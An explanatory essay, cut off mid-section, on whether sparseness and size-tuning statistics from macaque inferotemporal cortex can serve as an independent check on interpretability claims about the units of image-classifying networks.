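# Inferotemporal Cortex Statistics as a Test of Interpretability Claims About Vision Networks

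## What is being compared, and what would count as validation?

The inferotemporal cortex (IT) is a region of the temporal lobe and the last mainly visual stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Neurophysiologists have recorded from it in macaques for decades and describe its neurons partly through summary statistics, such as how unevenly a neuron responds across many pictures, or how far an object can grow or shrink before the neuron's response falls by half. Researchers can compute the same statistics for the units of artificial networks that classify photographs. These units are simple computing elements loosely modelled on neurons. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, did this for two well-known networks and found that some statistics matched those of IT and others did not.

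Interpretability research tries to establish what the internal parts of a trained network represent and do. Its conclusions are hard to check independently. A match with the brain could serve as a check, depending on what researchers compare and what kind of claim they want the match to support.

### From a picture to a table of numbers

Visual signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the primary visual cortex, and then through areas V2 and V4 to IT. Anatomists call this route the ventral visual pathway. The review *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) puts the delay between successive areas at about 10 milliseconds, so roughly 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye, activity that differs from image to image has spread through much of IT.

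The pathway has to identify objects even though the same object almost never casts the same image twice. V1 neurons respond to edges of a particular orientation at a particular place, so a chair that shifts to the left excites a different set of them. Many IT neurons have tolerance, meaning that they keep the same order of preference among objects over small to moderate changes of position and size. As a result, a weighted sum of the responses of a few hundred IT neurons is enough to identify an object despite such changes. Consistent with this role, lesions of IT can impair a monkey's ability to tell complex objects apart, although the deficits are not always severe and some studies found none.

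Experimenters measure a neuron's response by lowering a fine electrode into the tissue until its tip is close enough to pick up the neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. This is called extracellular recording because the tip stays outside the cell. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) recorded 674 neurons in two macaques this way for *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*. Each monkey was rewarded with juice for holding its gaze near a small dot while colour photographs of objects appeared for 105 milliseconds each, with no gap between them. The team counted each neuron's spikes from 71 to 210 milliseconds after an image appeared, to allow for the time signals take to reach IT, and averaged the count over about ten repetitions.

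That leaves one coarse number per neuron per image. A single spike across ten presentations is 0.7 spikes per second, and the method cannot distinguish any weaker response from zero. The averaging also discards the timing of spikes within the window, though this seems to matter little, since DiCarlo and colleagues report that finer timing adds no significant information about which object the animal saw. Tanaka (2017), in *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*, explains that the team tested only one or two of the 674 neurons at a time and repeated the procedure for several months, so the "population response" to an image is a composite of separate recordings.

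A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition when these comparisons began, turns the same photograph into numbers. Each unit in the first layer takes a small patch of pixels, multiplies each pixel value by a learned weight, and adds up the products and a constant. It outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Units with identical weights cover the whole image, so the layer applies the same filter everywhere. A pooling step then condenses neighbouring outputs, for example by keeping only the largest. Later layers repeat the procedure on the results, and the final layer gives a score for each category. The second-to-last layer of AlexNet, the network that made this design dominant in 2012, has 4,096 units, so it produces 4,096 numbers for each photograph. A trained network in normal use returns the same numbers every time it is shown a photograph, whereas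 a neuron's spike count varies from one presentation to the next.

Both procedures produce a response matrix, a table with one row per image and one column per neuron or unit. The matrix of Lehky and colleagues has 806 rows, one for each photograph tested on every neuron, and 674 columns. They define selectivity as the unevenness of one neuron's responses to all the images (a column), and population sparseness as the unevenness of the whole population's responses to one image (a row).

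Showing the same 806 photographs to AlexNet produces a second table with the same rows and 4,096 different columns. Asking whether the network is like the brain then means comparing two tables of different widths, as xcorr explains in the blog essay *How can a neural network be like the brain?* The twelfth column of one table has no particular relation to the twelfth column of the other. A researcher can reduce each table to summary statistics and compare those, or fit a predictive mapping, a set of weights that combines the network's columns to reproduce each neuron's column as closely as possible.

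### Four kinds of interpretability claim

Suppose a unit in a late layer responds strongly to photographs of faces. Researchers might make several different claims about the unit or its layer, and evidence for one claim can be useless for another.

A claim about format concerns how the layer spreads information over its units. One example is the claim that any given image strongly activates only about one unit in twenty. This describes the pattern of large and small numbers in the response matrix, regardless of what the images show.

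"This unit detects faces" is a claim about content. It links the unit's high activations to a property of the images, and it can be wrong when two properties occur together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions networks that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. In such a network, a unit labeled "fish" might respond to fingers.

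A further, causal claim is that the network uses this unit to decide whether a picture contains a face. This means that switching the unit off would change the output. The response matrix cannot show this because it records only what activates the unit, not the unit's effects on the rest of the network. The direct test is to switch the unit off, which is called ablation, and see what happens to the output. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly treat explaining what activates a component and explaining its downstream effects as separate problems.

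A claim about the algorithm states how the network computes its answer, for instance by first locating eyes and a mouth and then testing their arrangement. Correct answers alone don't show which method the network used. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method that no one would use by hand and that researchers understood only in retrospect.

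Some writers reserve the word "mechanistic" for the more demanding claims. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which requires a valid explanation to refer to real entities inside the model, yield testable predictions and trace a step-by-step causal chain. Statistical correlations do not qualify. By that standard, claims about format and content are at most parts of an explanation. They are still worth checking, because if a unit is wrongly labeled a "face unit", any causal explanation that relies on the label will contain the same mistake.

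### The missing answer key

The usual way to label a unit is to collect the images that activate it most and name what they have in common. A person or a language model can do this. Checking whether the label is right is harder, because a trained network comes with no list of correct labels.

One option is to ask more people. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowds of human raters to compare five labelling methods for vision units, and its more economical choice of images and other refinements cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. Another is to automate the test. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a procedure in which an image generator produces pictures of the labelled concept and the unit's average activation to them becomes the basis of a score:

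score = (activation for this label − lowest activation for any label) / (highest − lowest)

If a unit averages 1 for "dog", 2 for "wheel" and 5 for "face", the label "wheel" scores 0.25 and "face" scores 1. A bad label will usually score low, so the score is a real test. But some label on the list always scores 1, even when the feature the unit responds to is not on the list.

Scoring methods can fail in cruder ways. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) ran two simple sanity checks on common metrics and found that the scores of many did not change after massive changes to the concept labels. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, lists the lack of accepted metrics among the field's main problems and warns of explanations that are artifacts of "human-imposed narratives".

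Cortex is an attractive comparison because neurophysiologists collected their data with no particular network in mind, so the expectations of whoever labelled the network's units cannot have influenced the data. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, call the brain the only universally agreed-upon example of intelligence and therefore a natural reference point for judging models.

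### Why inferotemporal cortex: the results of 2014

Two papers from James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT made IT the obvious candidate. Both used recordings from electrode arrays in two macaques, with 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. Each site can pick up signals from several neighbouring neurons at once.

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, showed the animals 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, at varying positions, sizes and angles, against unrelated backgrounds. They ran the same images through thousands of small convolutional networks. For each IT site, they used linear regression to fit a weighted sum of network outputs to the site's responses to some of the images, then tested the prediction on the rest. Networks that categorised objects better also predicted IT responses better. The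 correlation between the two abilities was 0.55 among networks with randomly drawn settings and 0.78 among networks optimised for categorisation without using neural data.

The team then built a stronger four-layer network, HMO, by selecting for performance on a separate set of images. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the response variation that is not trial-to-trial noise), almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below predicted 51.7% of the explainable variance in V4, so the order of the network's layers roughly matched the order of the brain's areas.

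Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, compared how well a classifier could read an object's category from IT and from a network. They used 1,960 images in seven categories. To make the comparison fair, they took equal numbers of recording sites and network units, 80 of each in the main test, and added noise to the units to match the recordings. The best network, by Zeiler and Fergus, equalled IT in categorisation, but it failed to predict more than 40% of the explainable variance in the IT responses. The V4 recordings predicted IT responses about as well as the networks did, but supported much poorer categorisation. Predicting IT responses is evidently different from matching IT's categorisation performance, and Cadieu and colleagues wrote that any similarity of computational mechanism was "yet to be determined".

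These figures are now dated. Feather and colleagues report that on a classic macaque IT benchmark, network predictions have reached about 90% of the level at which one animal's responses predict another's. This measure differs from the one used in 2014, so the 90% is not directly comparable with the earlier 48.5%, but it does mean that the old benchmark is close to saturated. The 2014 papers used networks to learn about the brain. Using IT to check claims about a network's internal features reverses that inference, and neither paper set out to support this use.

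### Resemblance and a correct account

Comparing a network with the brain's inferotemporal cortex (IT) is different from checking whether a description of the network is correct. The network could closely resemble IT even if every label on its units were wrong.

Inferring one statement from the other requires further premises. If a unit's responses closely track those of a certain IT neuron, we can conclude that the label "face detector" is right for the unit only if we know that the neuron itself detects faces. We also need a measure of similarity on which a unit with some other function would have scored noticeably lower.

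Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with an artificial network of known architecture and tested whether the standard measures could identify that architecture from six candidates. Conditions were favorable, with no noise and the correct architecture always among the candidates. Linear regression, the method of the 2014 papers, succeeded for most layers but scored the wrong architecture highest for several. In one case it misidentified ResNet18, a purely feedforward network, as CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections. A neuroscientist with that result would have wrongly inferred that the system had feedback loops. Centered kernel alignment, which compares how two systems arrange the same images relative to one another, identified the correct architecture in every case tested, sometimes by a small margin. Because the experiment concerns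 architecture, it bears most directly on claims about algorithms, and a claim about content might still hold when the architecture is misidentified.

The premise about the neuron's own function is harder to establish. What IT does as a region is fairly well known, but little is known about what its individual neurons do. DiCarlo and colleagues show a typical neuron that responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object images, with no obvious sign of which features triggered it. They also state that the algorithm behind IT's responses is unknown. Even the account of the region's function may need revision. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) accepts that recognition depends strongly on IT but suggests that the area may be specialised for fine discriminations, mostly at the centre of gaze. Part of the difficulty is a circular problem described in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general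 filters*. An experimenter has to present a neuron's best stimulus to learn what the neuron encodes, but has to know what it encodes to choose that stimulus.

Predictive models have improved for more than a decade, but Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* that "prediction does not yield interpretation", and that V4 and IT still have nothing comparable to the compact mathematical description of V1. To address this, they borrow from interpretability research. For 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, they used a "digital twin", a deep network fitted to predict each neuron's responses, to find the images that should excite it most and least. A language model summarised what those images had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the summary. The twin predicted that the new pictures would drive 96.1% of the V4 neurons above the 95th percentile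 of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images.

This is strong evidence that the descriptions capture something, at least about the twins. But the study also raises a problem for using cortex as an independent standard. Its labels come from the same family of methods that a comparison with cortex was meant to check, and an opaque network evaluates them. The study covers no IT neurons, but if researchers extend the approach to IT, a match between a unit's label and a neuron's label could reflect a bias that both labelling procedures share.

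A failure to match is also inconclusive without extra premises. If a network recognises fish by detecting fingers, then an account that describes it that way is correct, whether or not any neuron in IT behaves the same way. The mismatch would count only against a claim that the network works as the primate brain does.

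## How is sparseness measured in inferotemporal cortex, and what values does it take?

Sparseness statistics bear on claims about format. Since the 1990s, neurophysiologists have measured how unevenly a single IT neuron responds across images (a column of the response matrix) and how unevenly a population of IT neurons responds to a single image (a row). Lehky and colleagues note that researchers sometimes used the column measure as a proxy for the row measure, and they credit Willmore and Tolhurst with pointing out in 2001 that the distinction matters. Willmore and Tolhurst called single-neuron selectivity "lifetime sparseness", and later papers such as *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* mention both terms.

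One kind of sparseness can be high while the other is at its minimum. Suppose all the neurons in a population had the same preferences and firing rates, and each responded to only one image in a hundred. Every column would be very uneven, but every row would be flat because all the neurons would fire equally to any given image.

### The formulas

Lehky and colleagues mainly used excess kurtosis. If r stands for each response in a column or row, and m for the mean of those responses, then:

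excess kurtosis = mean of (r − m)⁴ / [mean of (r − m)²]² − 3

The fourth power gives a few large deviations from the mean far more weight than many small ones. Dividing by the squared variance removes the units, and subtracting 3 makes the value zero for a normal distribution. Excess kurtosis is −1.2 for responses spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and 6 for an exponential distribution, which has many low rates and progressively fewer high ones. Adding a constant to all of a neuron's responses, or multiplying them by a constant, doesn't change their kurtosis.

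The other common measure comes from Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*:

a = (mean of r)² / mean of r²

If a neuron either stays silent or fires at one fixed rate, a is exactly the fraction of images that make it fire, hence the name "activity fraction". Low values therefore mean high selectivity, which is confusing. Vinje and Gallant reversed and rescaled the index in 2000:

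S = (1 − a) × n / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of images (for a column) or neurons (for a row). S is 0 when all the responses are equal and 1 when only one is above zero. Papers use both versions, so the same responses can have a sparseness of 0.65 in one paper and 0.36 in another.

Unlike kurtosis, the activity fraction depends on a neuron's background firing. A neuron that fires 20 spikes per second to nine images and 40 to a tenth has an S of 0.08, which suggests almost no selectivity. If 20 spikes per second is its spontaneous rate and the experimenter subtracts it, S rises to 1, while the excess kurtosis stays at 5.1.

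A third statistic, the Pareto tail index, describes only the largest responses. Lehky and colleagues took the top 10% of each column or row and fitted a curve for how quickly responses become rarer as they get larger. A negative index means that responses have an upper limit. An index of zero means that they become exponentially rarer as they get larger, and a positive index indicates a power law, under which very large responses are rare but continue to appear as the sample grows.

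### Four neurons that say nothing about the image

If three neurons fire 10 spikes per second to every image and a fourth fires 100, none of them distinguishes one image from another. S for each column is 0, and kurtosis is undefined for each column because the variance is zero. Each row contains the responses 10, 10, 10 and 100. Their mean is 32.5, which squares to about 1,056, and the mean of their squares is 2,575. So a is 1,056/2,575, or about 0.41, and S for each row is 0.59 × 4/3, or about 0.79.

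By this measure the population is very sparse, but only because one neuron is more active than the rest. The population's activity carries no information about what the monkey saw. Dividing each neuron's responses by its mean turns the row into 1, 1, 1, 1, and S falls to 0. Lehky and colleagues normalised their data this way to guard against the problem.

Their own illustration uses 99 neurons at 10 spikes per second and one at 100. Calculating both indices shows that S falls from 0.79 for the four neurons to 0.41 for the hundred, while excess kurtosis rises from −0.67 to 95. The two indices rank the populations in opposite orders because kurtosis depends mainly on how rare the exceptional neuron is, while S depends more on its share of the total activity.

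### What the recordings show

Rolls and Tovee tested 14 neurons in two macaques with 23 pictures of faces and 45 other pictures, mostly natural scenes. They had selected neurons that responded more than twice as strongly to the best face as to the best non-face. Even so, the average a was 0.65, or about 0.36 on the reversed scale. The neurons responded to more than one or two faces, and information about which face was present was distributed across the group. When Rolls and Tovee subtracted each neuron's spontaneous rate, the average a dropped to 0.33. For faces alone, the average after subtraction was 0.60. Whether these 14 neurons look sparse or widely responsive therefore depends on the baseline and the pictures.

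Lehky and colleagues had far more data, the matrix of 674 neurons by 806 photographs. They included every neuron they could isolate reliably for the whole session, without preselection, although this still leaves out cells that never fired while the electrode was advancing.

The table gives their results. Two of the figures, the normalised population means for kurtosis and for the tail index, come from the tabulation in *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* (Dong, Liu and Hu, 2017). "Normalised" means the team divided each neuron's responses by its mean rate over all the images. This does not affect the single-neuron values.

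| Measure | Single neuron | Population, raw | Population, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis, median | 1.88 | 9.61 | 7.98 |
| Excess kurtosis, mean | 3.50 | 12.51 | 17.35 |
| Activity-fraction index S, median | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Pareto tail index, mean | −0.43 | −0.05 | 0.19 |

The typical neuron, at 1.88, lies between a normal and an exponential distribution. Lehky and colleagues fitted seven standard distributions to the single-neuron data and found that the gamma, a skewed curve with one peak, fitted best, though not very accurately. They also checked for "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that respond to a single object. On average, a neuron's second-largest response was 89% of its largest, which is hard to reconcile with such cells.

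Population sparseness exceeds single-neuron selectivity on every measure, but the size of the gap varies widely. Normalisation removes about three-quarters of the gap on the activity-fraction index but only about a fifth on median kurtosis. It also moves the mean and median kurtosis in opposite directions, presumably because dividing by a very low mean rate turns a few neurons into extreme outliers for some images. Lehky and colleagues also report the normalised population mean kurtosis inconsistently. One passage gives it as 5.31, but another puts it 396% above the single-neuron mean, which fits 17.35. The medians are safer to compare with other figures.

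Measured sparseness also depends on the choice of photographs. To simulate an image set with more pictures that strongly drive each neuron, the team added 100 responses drawn from the neuron's top quarter. Mean single-neuron kurtosis fell from 3.50 to 2.47. Adding 100 weak responses instead raised it slightly, to 3.65. A similar procedure barely changed the population value. The team calls the effect on single neurons modest, but a 29% drop from a 12% change in the images is a reason to compare a network with IT only on the same photographs.

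### Why the population is sparser than its neurons

Lehky and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in dynamic range, meaning how widely a neuron's firing rate varies across images. Some neurons' firing rates range from very low to very high, while others' barely change.

Suppose, for example, that every neuron averages 20 spikes per second and has normally distributed responses, so each has an excess kurtosis of zero. Half of the neurons have a standard deviation of 1 spike per second and half have 3. For any one image, most responses lie close to 20, and the neurons with the larger standard deviation produce nearly all the extreme ones. The population's excess kurtosis is 1.92, even though no individual neuron is selective by this measure. Dividing each neuron's responses by its mean does not change this value, because the means are equal. Subtracting each neuron's mean and then dividing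 by its standard deviation reduces it to zero.

The recordings followed the same pattern. When the team divided each neuron's responses by their standard deviation, population sparseness dropped sharply, to below single-neuron selectivity. Removing the most selective 10% of neurons had little effect on population sparseness, but removing the 10% with the largest dynamic range greatly reduced it. In a simulated population where every neuron drew its responses from the same distribution, population sparseness and single-neuron selectivity agreed to within 2%. They differed again when each simulated neuron had its own distribution.

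This is good evidence about where the high population value comes from, and it makes the value less interesting as a target for networks. A layer could fail to match IT's population kurtosis only because its units have more similar ranges, even if they respond to the same things. Matching the value could be equally uninformative, because an engineer could bring a layer closer to 9.61 without changing the network's answers, by multiplying some units' outputs by a constant and dividing their outgoing weights by the same constant.

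### Sample size and the disagreement with Franco

Kurtosis also grows with the amount of data. Lehky and colleagues drew random subsets of their matrix, from 4 to 800 images and from 4 to 650 neurons, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times at each size. Both selectivity and population sparseness rose as the subsets grew, and population sparseness rose faster.

Part of the reason is that large responses are rare and a small sample tends to miss them. Sample size also limits how high kurtosis can go. The most uneven set of n responses, with one above zero and the rest at zero, has an excess kurtosis of about n − 5. With 20 images no neuron can score above roughly 15, however selective it is, whereas with 806 images the limit is about 801. Real neurons stay far below the larger limit, but the measured values still depend on sample size, so 1.88 is specific to 806 images and 9.61 to 674 neurons.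 Median population kurtosis was 9.3 in one of IT's three subregions and 4.9 in another, but some of that difference may come from the number of neurons recorded, which was 221 in the first and only 152 in the second.

The team also uses sample size to explain why its results directly contradict an earlier study. In *Neuronal selectivity, population sparseness, and ergodicity in the inferior temporal visual cortex* (2007), Franco, Rolls and colleagues reported that selectivity and population sparseness in IT were the same. They showed macaques 20 images of objects and faces and obtained an average a of 0.77 for both. They called the representation "weakly ergodic", a term from physics for systems in which following one component over time gives the same statistics as surveying all the components at once. They point out that a representation can be weakly ergodic only if the neurons' preferences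 are uncorrelated.

Lehky and colleagues count 44 neurons in that data set. In their own resampled data, the gap between the two statistics shrinks at small sample sizes while the error bars widen, so a study of that size could easily have missed it. Sample size is a plausible explanation, but the two papers also used different indices. Franco and colleagues used the activity fraction and scaled every neuron to the same mean rate before calculating population sparseness. Converted to the reversed scale, their result is about 0.24 for both quantities, compared with 0.29 and 0.36 in the larger data set. The gap between 0.29 and 0.36 is still a difference, but it is much smaller than the gap between 1.88 and 7.98.

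The studies also selected neurons differently. Franco and colleagues analysed only neurons whose responses differed significantly between images, while Lehky and colleagues kept every neuron they could isolate. Because the studies differ in so many ways, the larger one is the better guide to whether a gap exists. The size of the gap depends on the index.

### From tails to features

Lehky and colleagues also argued from these statistics that each IT neuron responds to a fairly simple feature, and that the number of different features is "indefinitely large". This makes their paper an early test of whether such statistics can show what neurons represent, an inference that interests interpretability researchers.

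The argument starts with the single-neuron tail index of −0.43. A negative index means that a neuron's responses have a ceiling, so adding images eventually stops producing stronger responses. If a few hundred ordinary photographs are enough to get near the ceiling, the feature that drives the neuron must be common, and therefore not very complex. Across the population, the index is close to zero for raw rates and positive after normalisation, so adding neurons keeps revealing some that respond to a given image more strongly than any before. The team inferred that each image contains a very large number of features to which different neurons are tuned. They compare this to cutting one picture into many different jigsaw puzzles and pooling all the pieces. If they are right, this is evidence against theories in which the brain assembles every object from a small set of standard shapes.

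Dong and colleagues tested the reasoning in reverse by simulating populations in which the conclusion was true by construction. They used 10,000 neurons and 2,000 images, and let each neuron respond to at most 100 or 200 images chosen at random. Population sparseness exceeded single-neuron selectivity in most of the simulations, as in the recordings. The exceptions were noise-free cases in which mean kurtosis was higher for single neurons than for the population, for example 124 against 91.

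They regard this as support for the original interpretation, but the support is weak. The simulations show that many simple features would produce the observed pattern, but not that a small number of features would fail to, and the evidence on dynamic range suggests that a small number might succeed. A row's kurtosis and tail index depend only on the numbers in the row, not on which neuron produced which number. If the neurons fell into ten groups, each tuned to one feature, and dynamic range varied widely within every group, the rows could also have heavy tails. Counting features would require looking at which neurons prefer which images.

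Dong and colleagues also found that the statistics are unstable. In one comparison, they generated responses from the same model and added two forms of random noise with the same mean and variance. Mean population kurtosis after normalisation was about 12 with one form and about 70 with the other. They conclude that the large variances limit the use of both kurtosis and the tail index for evaluating neural responses.

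### The same sparseness in V4 and IT

A statistic used to judge whether a network layer resembles IT should at least distinguish IT from the area that feeds into it. In *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness*, DiCarlo and Rust (2012) compared sparseness in the two areas in rhesus macaques. They were puzzled that IT neurons respond to a wide range of images, even though popular accounts describe neurons as increasingly selective for particular objects along the ventral pathway.

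In a comparison of V4 and IT neurons, average sparseness, the breadth of a neuron's tuning across natural images, was closely matched. In both areas, the average neuron responded at more than half of its highest observed rate to about 10% of natural images. IT neurons scored higher than V4 neurons on conjunction selectivity, the degree to which a neuron needs several visual features in combination, and on tolerance to changes such as shifting and scaling.

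The increases in conjunction selectivity and tolerance cancel out because the first narrows tuning and the second broadens it. If 10% of images contain a certain feature at a certain location, a neuron that detects it there responds to 10% of images. A neuron that requires two such features at once, each occurring independently, would respond to only 1%. If it then accepts the pair at any of ten locations, and no image contains the pair twice, it responds to 10% again. Its sparseness is the same as the first neuron's, but its response is much more useful for recognising objects. DiCarlo and Rust also found signs of this balance within each area, where sparser neurons tended to have higher conjunction selectivity and lower tolerance.

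This seriously limits the comparison with networks. A layer that matched the average sparseness of IT would match that of V4 equally well, so the match could not show that the layer had reached the IT stage of processing. It also could not show that the layer had built up tolerance, since a layer with little tolerance and little conjunction selectivity could have the same value.

It is less clear whether sparseness distinguishes IT from earlier areas. Lehky and colleagues report that kurtosis was substantially higher in IT than in an earlier study of V1, even after they adjusted for the smaller number of images in that study. But *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing no increase from V1 to V4. Together with the match between V4 and IT, this would suggest little or no increase along the pathway. The underlying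 studies used different images and measures, and the figures above show that either difference could be enough to reverse the order of the areas.

The link between sparseness and tolerance is also unsettled. Sharpee (2013) accepts that sparser neurons in V4 and IT tend to be less tolerant, but notes that studies disagree on whether tolerance and conjunction selectivity are directly related, with some finding an inverse relationship and others none. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* gives the example of a neuron that responded to few of the test shapes and was sharply tuned for size, position and orientation, and another that responded to many shapes and was broadly tuned on all three. Yet across the neurons tested, the more selective ones were better at keeping the same ranking of responses to the shapes when size, position or orientation changed. A neuron whose response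 drops quickly as an object grows or shrinks, and is intolerant in that sense, can therefore still be tolerant in the sense that the same object keeps producing its strongest response.

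## How is size tuning measured, and does a wide bandwidth mean tolerance to size?

Size-tuning bandwidth, the range of sizes over which a neuron's response stays above half its peak, is one of the statistics on which Tripp found networks close to IT. A wide bandwidth does not by itself show that a neuron can recognise an object at many sizes, because bandwidth describes the response to a single object and recognition depends on telling objects apart. For the same reason, a network that matches IT in bandwidth may not be able to recognise objects at many sizes.

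### Measuring bandwidth

An experimenter shows one object at a series of sizes and records the neuron's response to each. Size here means visual angle, the angle that the object spans at the eye. If the response peaks at some size and falls off on either side, then:

bandwidth = log₂(largest half-peak size / smallest half-peak size)

A half-peak size is one at which the response is half its maximum. If the half-peak sizes are 2 and 5.7 degrees, their ratio is 2.85 and the bandwidth is about 1.5 octaves. An octave is a doubling, so bandwidths of 2 and 4 octaves cover fourfold and sixteenfold ranges of size. Because the formula uses a ratio, sizes in degrees and pixels give comparable results. This is convenient for testing networks because, as Tripp notes, the conversion between pixels and degrees is not well defined.

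The result also depends on which object the experimenter scales. For the main set of IT measurements, Ito, Tamura and colleagues (1995), in *Size and position invariance of neuronal responses in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, first searched for the best stimulus for each cell. *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (Tanaka, 1996) describes the procedure, which Tanaka and his co-workers developed. They recorded each cell's responses to many models of animals and plants, filmed the effective ones and found the image that drove the cell most strongly. They then simplified this image step by step and called the simplest version that still evoked the maximal response the cell's "critical feature". For one cell, they reduced a water bottle to a vertical ellipse with a projection pointing downwards.

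When Ito and colleagues varied the size of the critical features, 21% of the cells responded over a range of more than 4 octaves and 43% over less than 2. The cells' best sizes ranged from 1.7 to 30 degrees. Tripp replotted the team's histogram and puts the most common bandwidth at about 1.5 octaves, but the spread is too wide for any single value to represent IT well. Tanaka suggests that the sharply tuned cells could be an intermediate stage in building size-independent responses. Alternatively, IT could process images in both size-dependent and size-independent ways.

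The largest bandwidths are the least certain. Tripp's replot marks cells whose half-peak range extended beyond the available sizes, so their bandwidths are only minimum values. Tanaka shows tuning curves for four cells, one tested from 0.8 to 26 degrees (5 octaves) and another from 0.8 to 54 degrees (about 6 octaves). If a cell still responds strongly at both ends of such a series, its bandwidth can't be measured. Successive sizes were also about an octave apart, so a bandwidth of 1.5 octaves is estimated from very few points.

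The bandwidths were measured in anaesthetised animals, whereas Lehky and colleagues measured sparseness in awake monkeys holding their gaze on a dot. A network that matched IT in both sparseness and bandwidth would therefore match figures from animals in two different states.

### Same bandwidth, different tolerance

Suppose an experimenter tests two units, A and B, with a star and a disc at three sizes and gets these responses:

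| | 2 degrees | 4 degrees | 8 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A, star | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Unit A, disc | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Unit B, star | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Unit B, disc | 15 | 5 | 15 |

Both units' responses to the star fall to half their peak at 2 and 8 degrees, so both have a bandwidth of 2 octaves. But only unit A is tolerant to size. It responds twice as strongly to the star as to the disc at every size, whereas unit B responds more strongly to the star at 4 degrees and to the disc at 2 and 8. An experimenter who used only the star would find no difference between the units.

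If the size is unknown, even unit A's response is not enough to identify the object, because a response of 10 could come from a small star or a medium disc. Adding a partner with the opposite preference, which responds to the disc with 10, 20, 10 and to the star with 5, 10, 5, solves this. Subtracting the partner's response from unit A's gives 5, 10, 5 for the star and −5, −10, −5 for the disc, so the sign identifies the object at every size. The same subtraction for unit B and a partner with the opposite preference gives −5, 15, −5 for the star and 5, −15, 5 for the disc. The sign for each object now changes with size, and no other choice of weights and threshold would separate the two objects at every size.

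A wide bandwidth can also result from a lack of selectivity. If a unit responds with 20 to every object at every size, its response never falls to half its peak, however wide the range of sizes tested, and does not distinguish between objects or sizes.

### What recognition needs

In 1983, twelve years before Ito and colleagues published their measurements, Schwartz, Desimone and colleagues tested IT cells with outlines made by adding regular bumps to a circle. They varied the number of bumps (the "frequency" of a Fourier descriptor) and their height (its "amplitude"). According to Tanaka, some cells responded specifically to a certain range of frequencies, and this preference was largely preserved when the outline's overall size changed.

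Two members of the group later found that a cell's response to a complex outline was far from the sum of its responses to the component outlines. IT therefore does not build its description of shape from Fourier descriptors. This does not undermine the finding about size, which requires only that the outlines differ from one another.

Tripp also reproduces data from a neuron that behaved much like unit A. Its relative responses to six shapes were roughly the same at all three sizes, but changing the size raised or lowered all the responses together.

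A further test is needed to show that recognition depends more on a preserved order of preference than on a steady firing rate. Li, Cox, Zoccolan and DiCarlo ran such a test in 2009 for changes of position and for clutter, the presence of other objects. *What response properties do individual neurons need to underlie position and clutter …* describes recordings from 68 IT neurons in two macaques. The animals saw a star, a triangle and a cross, alone or together, at three positions.

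Moving a neuron's preferred object from its best position to its worst reduced the response by a median of 35.9%. Yet linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the neurons' responses with a threshold, detected whether a given object was present at any position with 69.1% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Other objects in the scene reduced the response to the preferred object by a median of 36.4%, but accuracy was still 68.9%. The team found no systematic relationship between a neuron's sensitivity to position and its weight in the classifier. These accuracies are modest partly because the population was small, and accuracy exceeded 80% with a simulated population ten times larger, built from copies of the recorded neurons.

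To find out which property made this possible, Li and colleagues simulated populations whose neurons responded to combinations of object and position. They rotated each neuron's tuning function by 30 to 60 degrees in the space of those two dimensions, so that its preferred object depended on position, just as unit B's preference depends on size. Populations whose neurons kept their order of preference were much better at recognising objects regardless of position, even though the team had matched the populations for number of neurons and approximate coverage of objects and positions. Across the simulations, preservation of this order predicted accuracy well, while steadiness of the firing rate predicted it only poorly.

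Sensitivity to position had an advantage, because only populations of position-sensitive neurons could also encode which object was at which position. Narrow size tuning could similarly be useful because it preserves information about how large an object appears.

Li and colleagues did not vary size, although they suggest that the principle extends to it. The star-and-disc example supports this suggestion, because the same problem arises for a weighted sum whether preferences reverse with size or with position. A more serious limitation is that the team trained the classifiers on every position used in the test, whereas they expect position-insensitive neurons to help in recognising an object at a position where it has never appeared before. Broad size tuning might similarly help an animal recognise a familiar object at an unfamiliar size, but only if the neuron's preference among objects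 stays the same across sizes.

### Two measures of tolerance

The finding that selective IT neurons are sharply tuned for size but good at keeping their preferences rests on two different measures of tolerance. For *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, Zhivago and Arun tested 99 neurons with eight silhouettes at 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 degrees and calculated both. Absolute tolerance is a measure of how steady the firing rate stays when a shape changes size:

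absolute tolerance = 1 − (R_max − R_min) / (R_max + R_min)

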